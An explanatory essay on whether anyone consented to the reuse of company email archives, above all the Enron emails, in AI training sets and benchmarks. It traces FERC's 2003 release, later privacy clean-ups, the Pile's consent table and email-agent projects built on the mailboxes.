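# Consent and the use of leaked, litigation and company archives to train and test AI models

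## Who could consent to the use of a company's emails

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on very large collections of text, then test the models to compare them. Much of the text comes from the open web, but some of the most used collections began as the private files of organisations, such as the emails of the energy company Enron, which a US regulator published in 2003, and documents that tobacco companies handed over in lawsuits. The people who wrote these files were doing their jobs, and nobody asked them about machine learning. Even for a single message, it is hard to say who could have given permission on behalf of the writer or the people mentioned in it.

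The message is invented. Martin works for a freight company and writes to Carol, who works for one of its customers:

> Carol, Joan won't be on Thursday's call. Her MS has flared up again and she'll be at home until March at least, so send the contract drafts to me. She hasn't told many people here, so please keep it to yourself. Martin

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a chronic disease of the nervous system. Suppose the freight company later comes under investigation, an agency publishes its mail, a university packages the mail for researchers, and an AI company trains a model on that package. At least seven parties would then have some claim over the three-sentence email.

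- Martin, the author, can agree to the reuse of his own words. He has disclosed Joan's illness, but that doesn't make it his to disclose.
- Carol, the recipient, has a copy and can show it to people or not. Her copy sits on her own employer's server, so a second company holds the message too.
- Joan, the person discussed, has the most to lose and no copy. Only she can permit the sharing of her diagnosis. She has no say over the contract drafts.
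- The freight company runs the mail system and usually owns the copyright in what its staff write at work. It can open the mailboxes to its lawyers, or sell them. It may not know that Joan is ill.
- The releasing body (the agency here, elsewhere a court, legislature, company or leaker) acts on its own power. An agency can publish lawfully without the agreement of anyone in the mailboxes.
- The dataset host, here the university, can set terms for people who download the files, and can delete its own copy but nobody else's.
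- The model developer can decide what to train on and can make promises about its own model.

Hosts of the Enron emails know that permission is missing. The Library of Congress warns users on its *Enron Email Dataset* page that they may need permission from holders of privacy or publicity rights. The original academic distributor asked users to "be sensitive to the privacy of the people involved", in a notice that survives in DataHub's *Enron Email Dataset* (2008). Both leave the matter to users, who have no practical way of asking the people in hundreds of thousands of messages.

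Asking every author for consent wouldn't help either. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that individuals can't consent to training on their data, partly because each person's private information appears in text that other people wrote. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob's reply about custody, which still reveals the divorce, and deleting their whole conversation would still leave Bob's message to Charlie. They also found a real case in the Enron emails, where an employee had sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who didn't work at Enron, to set up insurance.

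*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) calls Joan's kind of exposure tie-based because an observer learns about her through someone she knows. It also describes similarity-based exposure, in which facts about one person support guesses about similar people. If Martin had mentioned a strongly heritable disease, Joan's children would belong on the list of parties. *Your Data Is My Data* (Kamleitner and Mitchell) argues that data protection rules are poorly suited to these cases because they are based on one party sharing information with another and leave out everyone else.

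### What valid consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description", and the consent counts only if the person giving it is informed, acts voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. European law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give, according to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary by the board of EU privacy regulators. For health data, consent generally has to be explicit too. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data in Europe, so a use without it isn't necessarily unlawful, but these conditions are still a fair statement of what people mean by consent.

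The closest Martin came to consenting was accepting his employer's email policy in his first week. Such policies typically tell staff that the company owns the email system, may read messages sent through it and may disclose them when the law requires.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) presume that consent bundled into non-negotiable terms was not freely given, and consider it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. They allow exceptions. For example, employees can freely consent to being filmed in their office if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere. An employee who rejects the company's email policy gets no comparable alternative, and so has little choice but to accept it.

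Martin could hardly have foreseen language models, but that alone may not rule out informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that informed consent in medicine is usually thought compatible with ignorance of side effects that science has yet to discover. But a trial participant knows that there is a trial, whereas Martin knew only that there was an email system.

Standards differ on how specific consent must be. The EDPB wants a separate consent for each purpose and rejects "improving user experience" as too vague, whereas US federal rules have since 2018 let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. So a very general permission can sometimes count, but it still has to describe the act somehow. A clause about disclosure "when the law requires" describes handing emails to a court or an agency. It is a stretch to say that it covers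 publishing them to the world, and even more of a stretch to say that it covers training a commercial model.

Training differs most from older uses when a person wants to withdraw consent. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the temporality problem. A person can agree at a given moment but can't take the agreement back in the same way, because their data continues to influence the model's parameters unless the developer retrains it. They add that effects may linger even after retraining. That seems too strong if the developer starts from scratch and leaves the person's emails out, since the new model would never have been trained on them. But few developers would pay to do that for Joan.

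An offer to remove material later doesn't make up for the lack of consent at the start. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, discusses a set of face photographs whose subjects had agreed to non-commercial research. The artist Trevor Paglen and the scholar Kate Crawford showed the pictures in Milan and Paris, in exhibitions critical of AI training data, and Crawford said that people who recognised themselves could ask for removal. By then, photographs of the faces taken by visitors and the press had spread across social media, and one was on sale at Getty Images. Lyons, who helped make the set and so is a party to the dispute, got the Getty picture taken down after several days but could not undo the rest. He also argues that downloading a dataset gives nobody the right to change the terms its subjects agreed to. The people in a company archive are in a weaker position because they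 never agreed to any terms that a later user could break.

Consent can sometimes reasonably be presumed if most people would agree and nothing suggests that this person wouldn't. For the lunch plans and meeting rooms that fill an office mailbox, that argument is not absurd. But Joan had told hardly anyone, which suggests she would not have agreed. Even fully valid signed consent from Martin would cover only Martin. Joan accepted the policy for her own use of the mail system, and Carol accepted a different company's policy.

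### Contextual integrity

If every use of an archive needed the consent of everyone in it, historians and reporters would have little to work with. Language-model researchers often use a theory of privacy that gives consent a smaller role. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting, such as a clinic, a school or a workplace, so patients can share personal information with their doctors without losing privacy. Judging a flow requires stating five parameters, and their values for Martin's email differ at each stage as it is passed on.

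| Parameter | Martin's email | After publication | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A colleague of Joan's | An agency | A dataset host |
| Recipient | One business contact | Anyone | A developer, and possibly the model's users |
| Subject | Joan | Joan | Joan |
| Type of information | A diagnosis, to explain an absence | The same | The same |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence | By official decision, with no limit on passing it on | The host's terms, if it sets any |

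The subject and type of information stay the same, so a rule based only on sensitivity can't distinguish between the three columns. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) generates test cases the same way. In one, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and the person asking about it is a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger or a journalist, depending on the version. Jordan has given explicit permission to share the information in all five versions, but most readers will still want to know whether Jordan meant that permission to include the journalist.

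Even the first column is open to argument, because the email doesn't show how Martin found out, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) maintain in *Position* that an analysis with any parameter missing is inconclusive. Martin may have told Carol because Joan asked him to, or he may have broken Joan's confidence, in which case his email was the first breach, years before any agency became involved.

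In Nissenbaum's theory, consent is one possible condition for passing on information. Others include "in confidence", "required by law" and "buy". A release without consent is therefore not automatically a violation, and a release that breaks an existing norm may still be justified. Nissenbaum asks the evaluator to compare the old practice with the new one, first by who gains and loses, then by ethical and political values, and then by the purposes of the setting. In a fraud investigation, the comparison may well favour publishing what executives wrote about their trades. It doesn't support publishing Joan's diagnosis, which exposes no fraud, and colleagues who expect their emails to become public will stop telling each other why somebody is away.

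This makes two common defences of reuse look weaker. The first is that the material is already public. Nissenbaum answers a similar claim about court records by pointing out that putting a courthouse's paper files online changes who receives them and the conditions of access. The second is that the release was legal. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

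Nissenbaum's theory has its own problems with archives. It favours established norms by default, and Nissenbaum concedes that critics may see those norms as serving only the powerful. At work, the established norm may simply be that the employer can read everything. The theory's five parameters also leave out what the recipient does with the information. If a researcher downloads the freight company's emails to study how people file messages, then trains a chatbot on them a year later, the use changes without any new transfer of information. Nissenbaum reports a colleague's proposal to add use as a sixth parameter and is "increasingly persuaded" that it may be needed, because companies can acquire data through takeovers even where the law restricts or forbids its transfer between them.

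### What a model does with the message

The importance of that missing parameter depends on what a model retains. Ciston (2025) explains that a model is the saved output of a training process, in effect a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. For example, the model should learn to predict "up" after "Her MS has flared". Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand office emails if the developer wants a model that drafts them.

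Most of what a model learns from one email is general, such as how people explain absences or sign off. Sometimes it retains the specific text and can reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. They check for this with extraction tests, which try to get a model to output passages from its training data. Brown and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. Larger models in that family memorised more, and unusual passages are especially likely to be memorised. A passage about a named colleague's illness is more unusual than a request for contract drafts. If a model reproduces it for a user, that is a new flow with a new recipient, and the same five parameters apply to it without the need for a sixth.

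An archive can also end up in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules for comparing models. A benchmark built from real emails usually circulates the emails themselves, so they are exposed whether or not a model memorises them. A benchmark can use invented material instead. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 97 everyday scenarios in which sharing one person's data exposes someone else, then tested eight openly available models on them. Six of the eight scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to several people, but the correct answer was always yes, so that result means little. The models did worse at naming the other people affected, with seven of the eight scoring below 74%. All eight were Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 models, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

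### How archives get out

A company's emails can reach the public or an AI developer in several ways. A regulator can collect them for an investigation and publish them. In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant documents, a process US lawyers call discovery, and some of those documents become public as exhibits or under a settlement. A legislature can pass a law that orders files to be opened. An owner can sell the files, alone or with the rest of the business. Thieves can copy the files and post them online.

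People's chance to object depends on how the emails leave the company. A company under investigation or in court has lawyers who can ask for material to stay sealed, but they act to protect the company. In discovery, the lawyers deal with custodians, the people whose mailboxes or files the parties collect. If Martin is a custodian, Joan's diagnosis is collected with his mailbox even if hers is not. A notice to custodians would go to him, and to Joan only if she were one too. When a law releases the emails, people can lobby before it passes if they know they are in the files. A sale needs only the agreement of the seller and the buyer, unless a rule or contract requires more. After a theft, people have nobody to petition until copies are already circulating.

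## How a US regulator made the Enron emails public

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, reported healthy profits until it went bankrupt in 2001, and several of its executives later went to prison for fraud. Its emails became public through an investigation separate from the fraud cases. California had suffered blackouts and very high electricity prices in 2000 and 2001. In February 2002 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity and gas markets, began investigating whether traders had manipulated prices. At least 200 companies and public bodies gave FERC records, and most asked it to keep them confidential. Enron's records included the mailboxes of about 150 people, mostly senior managers.

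### Three weeks in March

FERC said in a notice on 5 March 2003 that it would make nearly all of this material public, and gave any "submitter of information with a confidentiality interest" seven days to comment. Enron could object because it had submitted the mailboxes, but the people who wrote the emails were not submitters. The Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices, printed the notice on 12 March, the last day for comments.

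Eighteen organisations and the federal prosecutor for southern Texas replied. The organisations were mostly energy companies, with some cities, public utilities and banks, and one campaign group. Enron did not reply, and nor did any union or other group representing employees.

FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information*, issued on 21 March 2003, rejected almost every objection to the release. The commissioners wanted the public to see the evidence behind their decisions on the California crisis. They were not responding to a freedom-of-information request. Six were pending, but all asked for far less. The commissioners conceded that companies might cooperate less with future investigations, and said they would use subpoenas if that happened. The prosecutor had more success than the companies. He identified particular documents and explained how publishing them would interfere with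 criminal cases, and the commissioners withheld them.

Three companies or groups of companies had objected to the release of personal information about employees, including private conversations on recorded phone lines. In paragraph 17 of the order, FERC accepted that the law allowed it to withhold such material but gave several reasons for publishing it. It said that some voices on the tapes would be hard to identify and that redaction would take too long. It also said the records were connected to the inquiry, because the tapes captured trading and some personnel files were evidence, since employees had described trading strategies in their performance appraisals. Staff had also chatted about their private lives during business calls, which FERC called "unfortunate, but not sufficient to override the public's need" for a full and timely record.

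The appraisals are a fair example of private documents that the public had some reason to see. The point about unidentifiable voices does not apply to emails, which usually include the sender's and recipient's names.

A footnote to paragraph 17 allowed one exception. If a file contained identification numbers or benefits information that was irrelevant to the investigation and could seriously harm someone, the company could submit a redacted copy. FERC issued the order on a Friday, and the deadline was the following Monday, 24 March. One company met it, but Enron again did not. FERC later described this as an invitation to "companies or individuals", but the footnote mentions only companies.

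Under the order, companies also had no right to object to the release of anyone else's submissions. A customer who had written to Enron in confidence therefore could not object to the release of the copy in Enron's mailbox. If Martin's freight company had been in Enron's place, Carol's employer could not have objected on her behalf or Joan's.

FERC put the files online on 26 March, the same day it published its staff's final report. The report attributed the conditions for manipulation to a supply shortage and a badly designed market, according to FERC's *Commission Readies Tough Action Based on Staff Report Citing Market Manipulation* (2003). The files included more than 1.6 million Enron emails, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013).

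### Objections after the release

Two days later, Enron filed the first of seven motions to remove material. Employees phoned FERC's enforcement hotline, worried that their personal information was on the internet. On 4 April Enron asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to have all its emails taken offline for at least ten days so that certain information could be removed. The court ordered the removal on 7 April, and FERC took the emails down the same day, after they had been online for twelve days.

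FERC's notice of 7 April 2003 gave employees their first formal way to object. They and anyone else whose details appeared in the emails had until 17 April to write to a special address. Requests had to be "detailed and specific", with enough information for staff to find each document. This was hard because the emails were now offline. Anyone who hadn't already searched them had to work from memory, and couldn't request the removal of emails they didn't know others had sent about them.

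The requests covered 141,379 documents, about 8% of the Enron emails that FERC had taken down, and FERC put the others back online. The 141,379 included duplicates, and staff eventually reviewed 124,697 distinct documents. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) gives the results of the three rounds.

| Date of order | Cleared for re-release | Withheld permanently | Share withheld |
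|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2003 | 12,057 | 5,128 | 30% |
| 23 December 2003 | 52,828 | 15,806 | 23% |
| 8 March 2004 | 30,727 | 8,151 | 21% |
| Total | 95,612 | 29,085 | 23% |

The 29,085 documents that FERC withheld included spam as well as social security numbers, home telephone numbers, personal photographs and performance evaluations, so the total is not a count of privacy violations. A year earlier, FERC had used performance evaluations as its example of useful evidence. The total is also not quite final, because Enron checked the documents that FERC had cleared, found more personal information and eventually asked FERC to hold back another 1,250 from the December batch alone. FERC admitted in its *Order on Rehearing and on Motion on Disclosure of Information* (2003), and again in its *Order on Rehearing* (2004), that staff had cleared some personal documents by mistake.

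FERC found that "over 76%" of the contested emails were related to the investigation, and took this as a rebuke to Enron. The figure overstates how many were relevant, because by FERC's own description the documents it cleared included blank messages, news clippings and notices of meetings. The review also covered only emails that somebody had reported, so it did not measure how much personal information was in the other 92%. In October 2003, while the review was still going on, Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) described publicly readable messages about romances.

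FERC staff could withhold a whole document but not part of one. California's attorney general, state agencies and two utilities asked for redacted versions of emails that mixed personal details with evidence. FERC refused because its software couldn't black out part of a document. Staff would have had to print each email, mark it by hand and scan it back in.

The commissioners accused Enron of trying to cover up "its own lack of diligence". This criticism of Enron seems right, since the company had lawyers and two chances to respond before the release, and took neither chance. But its employees, many of whom had left by then, bore the consequences. FERC accepted that Citrus and Northern Border Partners, two pipeline businesses in which Enron was a partner, might not have received proper notice, so it held back their documents and gave them another seven days to comment. Employees who had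 never submitted anything to FERC had at least as good an excuse for missing a notice addressed to submitters.

### From FERC's website to Hugging Face

The emails were of little use in the form FERC had posted them in. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International were building a software assistant with US military funding and wanted real office email to test it on. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. In Quartz's *The emails that brought down Enron still shape our daily lives*, she recalled that she found it odd to pay for a disk of public-domain data and said that "after that, we just gave it away for free."

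A team at SRI repaired the files, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon distributed them. According to Cohen's description in the Library of Congress catalogue, this version omits attachments, as well as some messages that affected employees had asked to have deleted. It became the standard research dataset and has been used in AI training sets and benchmarks.

Published counts of the Enron emails vary because they refer to different versions. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in their raw files. Cohen's version has 517,431, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set*. Removing duplicates and folders generated by the mail software brought the number down to about 200,000, a reduction mostly unrelated to privacy.

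Lawyers used another version of the emails that kept the attachments. EDRM, a standards organisation for electronic legal discovery, distributed it for training and software testing, and Amazon's cloud service hosted it from 2012. In spring 2013 the website BeyondRecognition told EDRM, FERC, Amazon and two law-enforcement bodies that the files still contained social security numbers. According to *Lessons from EDRM/FERC/Enron data privacy breaches* (2013), most of the people exposed had worked for Enron, but others were contractors or employees' spouses and children.

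Within weeks EDRM and Nuix, a company that sells software for searching such files, released a cleaned version. *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (Dissent, 2013) reprinted their announcement, which also advertised Nuix but gave specific counts. Nuix had found more than 10,000 items to remove, nine years after FERC finished its own review. These included 572 with social security or other national identity numbers, 292 with dates of birth, 60 with credit card numbers and 532 with highly personal matter, such as medical or legal problems. Some of the items were staff lists, so the identity numbers alone belonged to thousands of people.

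EDRM has stopped offering both of its uncleaned versions because they contain personal data, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. But in 2026 a group called Intellekt published an edition based on one of them, v2, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The edition, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, contains 1,226,178 messages and 453,832 attachments, and its suggested uses include benchmarks for AI agents. Intellekt searched the full text by several automated methods, checked the results against a written privacy policy, and removed the following:

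| Reason for removal | Messages | Attachments |
|---|---|---|
| No readable text | 0 | 34,554 |
| Home contact details | 727 | 3,680 |
| Serious or stigmatised medical information | 156 | 27 |
| Government identity number | 95 | 698 |
| Personal finances | 17 | 14 |
| Divorce, custody or abuse | 13 | 7 |
| Risk to a child or family | 5 | 5 |
| Password or other credential | 2 | 31 |
| Private personnel information | 0 | 34 |
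| Personal legal matter | 0 | 1 |

Intellekt removed another 96 attachments because they belonged to deleted messages. The first row makes the clean-up look bigger than it was, because the attachments in it were mostly small images, media files and fonts that Intellekt couldn't read and removed as a precaution. It deleted only 1,015 messages, 0.08% of the total. The policy keeps routine mentions of health and family, some expired payment-card details and three home addresses. Joan's diagnosis would probably count as serious if the software recognised "her MS" as an illness. Intellekt warns that sensitive material may remain.

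It also can't identify which earlier release its copy came from, so it can't establish whether anyone had already cleaned that copy. The 793 messages and attachments with government identity numbers suggest that nobody had done so thoroughly.

### Copies out of reach

Each clean-up changed one host's files but not the copies people had already downloaded. The Library of Congress copied Cohen's dataset in January 2019, so later deletions at Carnegie Mellon would not affect its copy. Academic Torrents offers the same dataset, listed as *Enron Email Dataset*, through a file-sharing network in which users download from one another, so no single host can withdraw it. EDRM withdrew v2, but it became available again from an old copy someone had kept.

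MuckRock's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing from the Department* found that the official online collection of Enron emails and scanned documents had been inaccessible since at least August 2013. The contractor hosting it said that FERC was reviewing the material and that the collection might never return. The emails were available in several other places, so its removal did not protect the people in them.

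Removing sensitive material from the emails can make the privacy problem slightly worse, because anyone with both an old copy and a new one can compare them to find what somebody judged too private to publish. FERC recognised a similar problem in 2004, when it refused to publish a list of Enron documents for fear of disclosing personal information. Intellekt asks users who find sensitive material to report the file and message number in an open discussion, without repeating the text. This is a practical way to get the material removed, but it also lets anyone with an older copy find it.

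### Two managers in the archive

Vincent Kaminski ran a research group of about 50 people at Enron and had repeatedly warned about practices there. FERC published his mailbox with the rest. A reporter for MIT Technology Review who browsed his sent mail in 2013 found a home phone number, his wife's name and an unflattering opinion of a former colleague.

At the time of the release, Kaminski was most disturbed that his exchanges about personnel complaints and job candidates had become public. One candidate he had interviewed was upset about it. These emails embarrassed Kaminski, but they did more harm to the people he was discussing, who had even less chance to object. He later worked at Citigroup, and he told the magazine that "LTOL", for "let's take this offline", became common in business email in the years after Enron. Fear of lawsuits and regulators could explain that habit without the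 Enron release, though the release may have contributed.

Mitchell Taylor, a former managing director, was less troubled by the release in an interview aired on the podcast 99% Invisible. He said the press was so hostile to Enron by 2003 that the emails seemed like one more piece of bad news, and that as far as he knew nothing in them had harmed him. But he remembered expecting privacy advocates to speak up for the staff and finding that "there was no one coming to your defense".

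### What FERC's purpose justifies

FERC's reason for making the archive public was a good one for part of it. Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, reconstructed how FERC staff reached their findings. The central evidence was a set of internal memos from 2000 that described Enron's trading schemes. In one scheme, called Death Star, Enron collected payments for relieving congested power lines without moving any electricity. Staff also cited a few emails. In one, an Enron employee complained that the city of Glendale's utility didn't want to join some profit-sharing deals. The utility had said it knew nothing of Enron's practices, but FERC took the email to mean that it at least knew something was going on.

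Hemminger could not see why another email, about a $51,000 bookkeeping error, counted as evidence that Enron had sold reserve power it didn't have. FERC said it wanted this kind of scrutiny, but readers need the surrounding messages to tell whether the staff understood an email correctly. So there was a case for publishing much more of the traders' business correspondence than the few emails quoted in the staff report.

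That case is much harder to extend to everything in 150 mailboxes. Pat Wood, who chaired FERC at the time, told the podcast that 95% of the emails "were about nothing that we were interested in". He added that outsiders might have found something his staff had missed, which would support a somewhat wider release. But a social security number doesn't help anyone judge a decision about electricity prices. Fourteen months after deciding that the public's need outweighed employees' privacy, FERC came to the same view, writing in its May 2004 order that "the release of personal information would serve no public interest".

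FERC's best defence is the workload. Staff took almost ten months to review 124,697 documents, and at that pace 1.6 million emails would have taken about ten years. But software could have found many of the worst items. The blogger distler (2006) remarked in *Disclosure* that anyone with a rudimentary pattern-matching program could pick out the social security and credit card numbers of former Enron employees. FERC could have run such a search before publishing. It could also have released the emails cited in the staff report on 26 March and held back the rest until employees could check them. Wood said that privacy was not "front and center as much as it would be today", although three of the responses to his agency's notice had raised it.

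The official email collection and the databases of Enron's bidding, pricing and trading were no longer public by the time MuckRock looked for them. Copies of the emails survived because researchers and software companies wanted examples of office correspondence. The databases would probably have been more useful to anyone checking FERC's conclusions about the market.

Those researchers had their own reasons for using the emails, some of them good. Without the Enron emails, as MIT Technology Review points out, only people with access to company servers could have studied business email. But research use needs its own justification, separate from the wish to explain regulatory decisions in 2003. Its benefits have to be weighed against the privacy of people who mostly had nothing to do with the fraud, as a note to users of a later version at UC San Diego reminds them. Wood had no idea that the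 emails had become research material until the podcast's reporter called him many years later. He said he would probably still release a lot of them, but only after taking much more care to remove the personal parts, and he apologised to the people whose privacy he had harmed.

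## The Enron emails in training sets and benchmarks

The first researchers to use the cleaned Enron emails wanted programs that could sort mail. In 2004 Klimt and Yang proposed the archive as a test for email classification, in which a program learns from how someone has filed old messages to predict the right folder for new ones. Other researchers needed only the senders and recipients. *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) includes a chart of 151 Enron executives, with a line between any two who had exchanged at least five messages.

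Training language models on the Enron emails brought a new risk for people in the archive, because a language model can output emails it has memorised, whereas a sorting program outputs only the name of a folder. The purpose was also different, since Klimt and Yang were studying email and developers of language models wanted one more kind of English to train on.

### The smallest part of the Pile

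EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released the Pile around the start of 2021. The training set contains 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources and is free for anyone to download. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, explain that they added the Enron emails because their other sources contained hardly any email. The emails are the smallest component, at 0.14% of the training mix, even though each full pass through the Pile includes them twice.

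To see whether the mix helped, Gao and colleagues trained models of the same design on equal amounts of text from the Pile and from two collections of web pages, then measured how well each model predicted text set aside for testing. The Pile model did clearly better on Enron emails, scoring 0.83 bits per byte against 1.05 and 1.33 for the web models (lower is better). But the test emails also came from Enron, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned how people write email or learned Enron's names, signatures and business. The Pile also contains 517,401 Enron messages, almost all of Cohen's version, which has many duplicates, so some of the test emails may have had copies in the training text.

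*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao among the models trained on the Pile. Some developers used only selected components, including Anthropic for an early research model and Microsoft and Nvidia for Megatron-Turing NLG. The datasheet lists neither model under Enron, so both were probably trained without the emails.

### The consent table

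Gao and colleagues took consent more seriously than most people who were building training sets at the time. They applied three tests to every component:

- **Public:** anyone can readily get the data on the internet without paying.
- **Within terms of service:** EleutherAI obtained and used the data in a way that it knew to be consistent with the host's terms.
- **Author consent:** the original authors agreed to the use, or should have expected uses such as research. Where this was unclear, the answer was no.

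| Component | Public | Within terms of service | Author consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web pages, GitHub code, old books from Project Gutenberg, Hacker News | Yes | Yes | No |
| Court opinions, Wikipedia, research preprints, PubMed articles, PubMed abstracts, Stack Exchange, US patents, grant abstracts, philosophy papers, European Parliament proceedings, Ubuntu chat logs, maths problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
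| Books3, BookCorpus2, film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, pages linked from Reddit | Yes | No | No |

The "yes" for Enron under terms of service means little to the people in the archive, because the terms are those of whoever hosts the dataset, and Enron's staff never agreed to them.

Gao and colleagues correctly record that the people who wrote the Enron emails did not consent to their use, but they included the emails in their dataset anyway. They comment that the US government collected the emails "as part of a criminal investigation", and that the people whose emails are in the dataset know this but had no chance to consent. The investigation was the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's inquiry into electricity prices, which was not criminal. Biderman and colleagues repeat the mistake by naming the Justice Department as the original collector. This makes the emails sound like evidence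 against the people who wrote them, most of whom were not suspected of anything.

The claim about awareness is a guess. Kaminski and Taylor knew about the release, and so did the employees who phoned FERC's hotline. But the archive also contains customers, job candidates and employees' relatives, who may never have heard of the release. EleutherAI could have told some of these people, but Biderman and colleagues report that it did not notify anyone or offer a way to withdraw.

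Gao and colleagues also argue that reusing material already in wide circulation does not add significantly to the harm, but they are discussing the five components in the last row of the table, which don't include Enron. Biderman and colleagues make a similar argument that does cover Enron, saying that everything in the Pile was already widely available online. This is true of the Enron emails, and anyone who wanted to read a particular manager's mail in 2021 could do so without the Pile. But the Pile delivered the emails to developers who wanted 825 GiB of text and had no interest in Enron, unlike the people FERC's release had reached. In 2022 EleutherAI had no plans to update the Pile, so later clean-ups of the emails don't reach its copy either.

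Some answers in the datasheet are hard to defend. One of its standard questions is whether the dataset contains confidential data, such as the content of people's non-public communications. Biderman and colleagues answer that they are not aware of any. When asked whether individuals can be identified from the data, they answer "Not applicable". But the Enron emails were originally non-public communications, and they are full of names. Biderman and colleagues were probably thinking of the Pile as a whole, and elsewhere they say they expect it to contain sensitive information, such as health or financial data.

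A bigger problem with the table is that it has no column for people who appear in a text without having written it. Court opinions get full marks because judges write them for the public, so it is reasonable to count judges as consenting authors. But the opinions also describe litigants, witnesses and victims of crime, and nobody asked for their consent. Courts have good reasons to publish without it. If Martin had agreed to the reuse of his email to Carol, the email would have passed all three tests with Joan's diagnosis still in it.

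EleutherAI deserves credit for publishing the table, since developers who don't disclose their sources avoid this kind of criticism. It also published code for building the Pile without chosen components, so a developer who objected to the table's "no" for Enron could leave out the emails, which make up 0.14% of the mix.

### An assistant trained on Enron's mailboxes

In 2025 OpenPipe, a company that makes tools for training models, used the Enron emails to build an agent called ART·E. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. ART·E answers questions about a user's mailbox by searching it and reading the messages it finds. Kyle Corbitt of OpenPipe described the project in a conference talk, *How to Train Your Agent* (2025).

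OpenPipe gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emails from a mailbox in batches of 20 and had it write questions that a user might ask about them, along with the answers. Removing unrealistic questions left a few thousand. OpenPipe then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. The model tried to answer each question by searching the mailbox, a second model compared the result with the reference answer, and the training program adjusted the first model to make successful behaviour more likely. The reward was slightly higher for using fewer searches, and the penalty was larger for a wrong answer than for a reply of "I don't know".

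Training on the Enron emails raised the accuracy of OpenPipe's assistant from about 40% to 96%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the general models OpenPipe compared it with, reached 90%. The computing time for the training run cost about $80. o3 is now an old model, but the result still shows why the emails are attractive to developers. A small team could use them to build a cheap and accurate assistant in about a week.

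Corbitt said OpenPipe chose Enron because a realistic test needs large, varied inboxes, and "you can't just go ask like a 1000 people" for their personal emails. This is a fair description of the consent problem, but OpenPipe used the mailboxes of about 150 people whom nobody had asked for consent. Corbitt also told the audience that the emails had become public through discovery in court cases, a mistake similar to EleutherAI's.

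ART·E looks the emails up, so it doesn't need to memorise them, and in that respect it is less worrying than a model pre-trained on them. But it is trained to find facts in someone's mail, and some of those facts are personal. Corbitt demonstrated it with a question about the plans of a person named in the emails. OpenPipe's published questions, *enron emails sample questions*, are written from the point of view of the mailbox's owner and include the owner's real email address. ART·E is still a worked example in *ART* (2025), OpenPipe's free training software, and OpenPipe has updated the example to use the newer Qwen 3.6. Developers who follow the example train their own models on the same people's mail.

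### Invented emails with real names

Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft tried to keep the setting of the Enron archive without its emails in *EmailBench* (September 2026). They searched the original mailboxes for recurring themes and working relationships, such as who reported to whom. They then used a program to produce 65 new messages and added a matching calendar, contacts and to-do lists. The material is set around 15 October 2001, seven weeks before Enron went bankrupt.

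The benchmark has 206 tasks. In one, an agent has to create folders for three projects and move the right emails into each. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands ran without an error. All eight are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. In every task the agent worked in the mailbox of "Vince Kaminski", the research manager whose real mailbox FERC had published. Thirty tasks specified a different user, but the test software ignored this and loaded Kaminski's mailbox.

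Inventing the messages removes the most serious exposure, because the benchmark contains neither employees' own words nor the illnesses, divorces and identity numbers they mentioned in passing. A synthetic version of Martin's mailbox would probably leave out Joan's diagnosis, unless the program that generated it had picked up illness as a theme.

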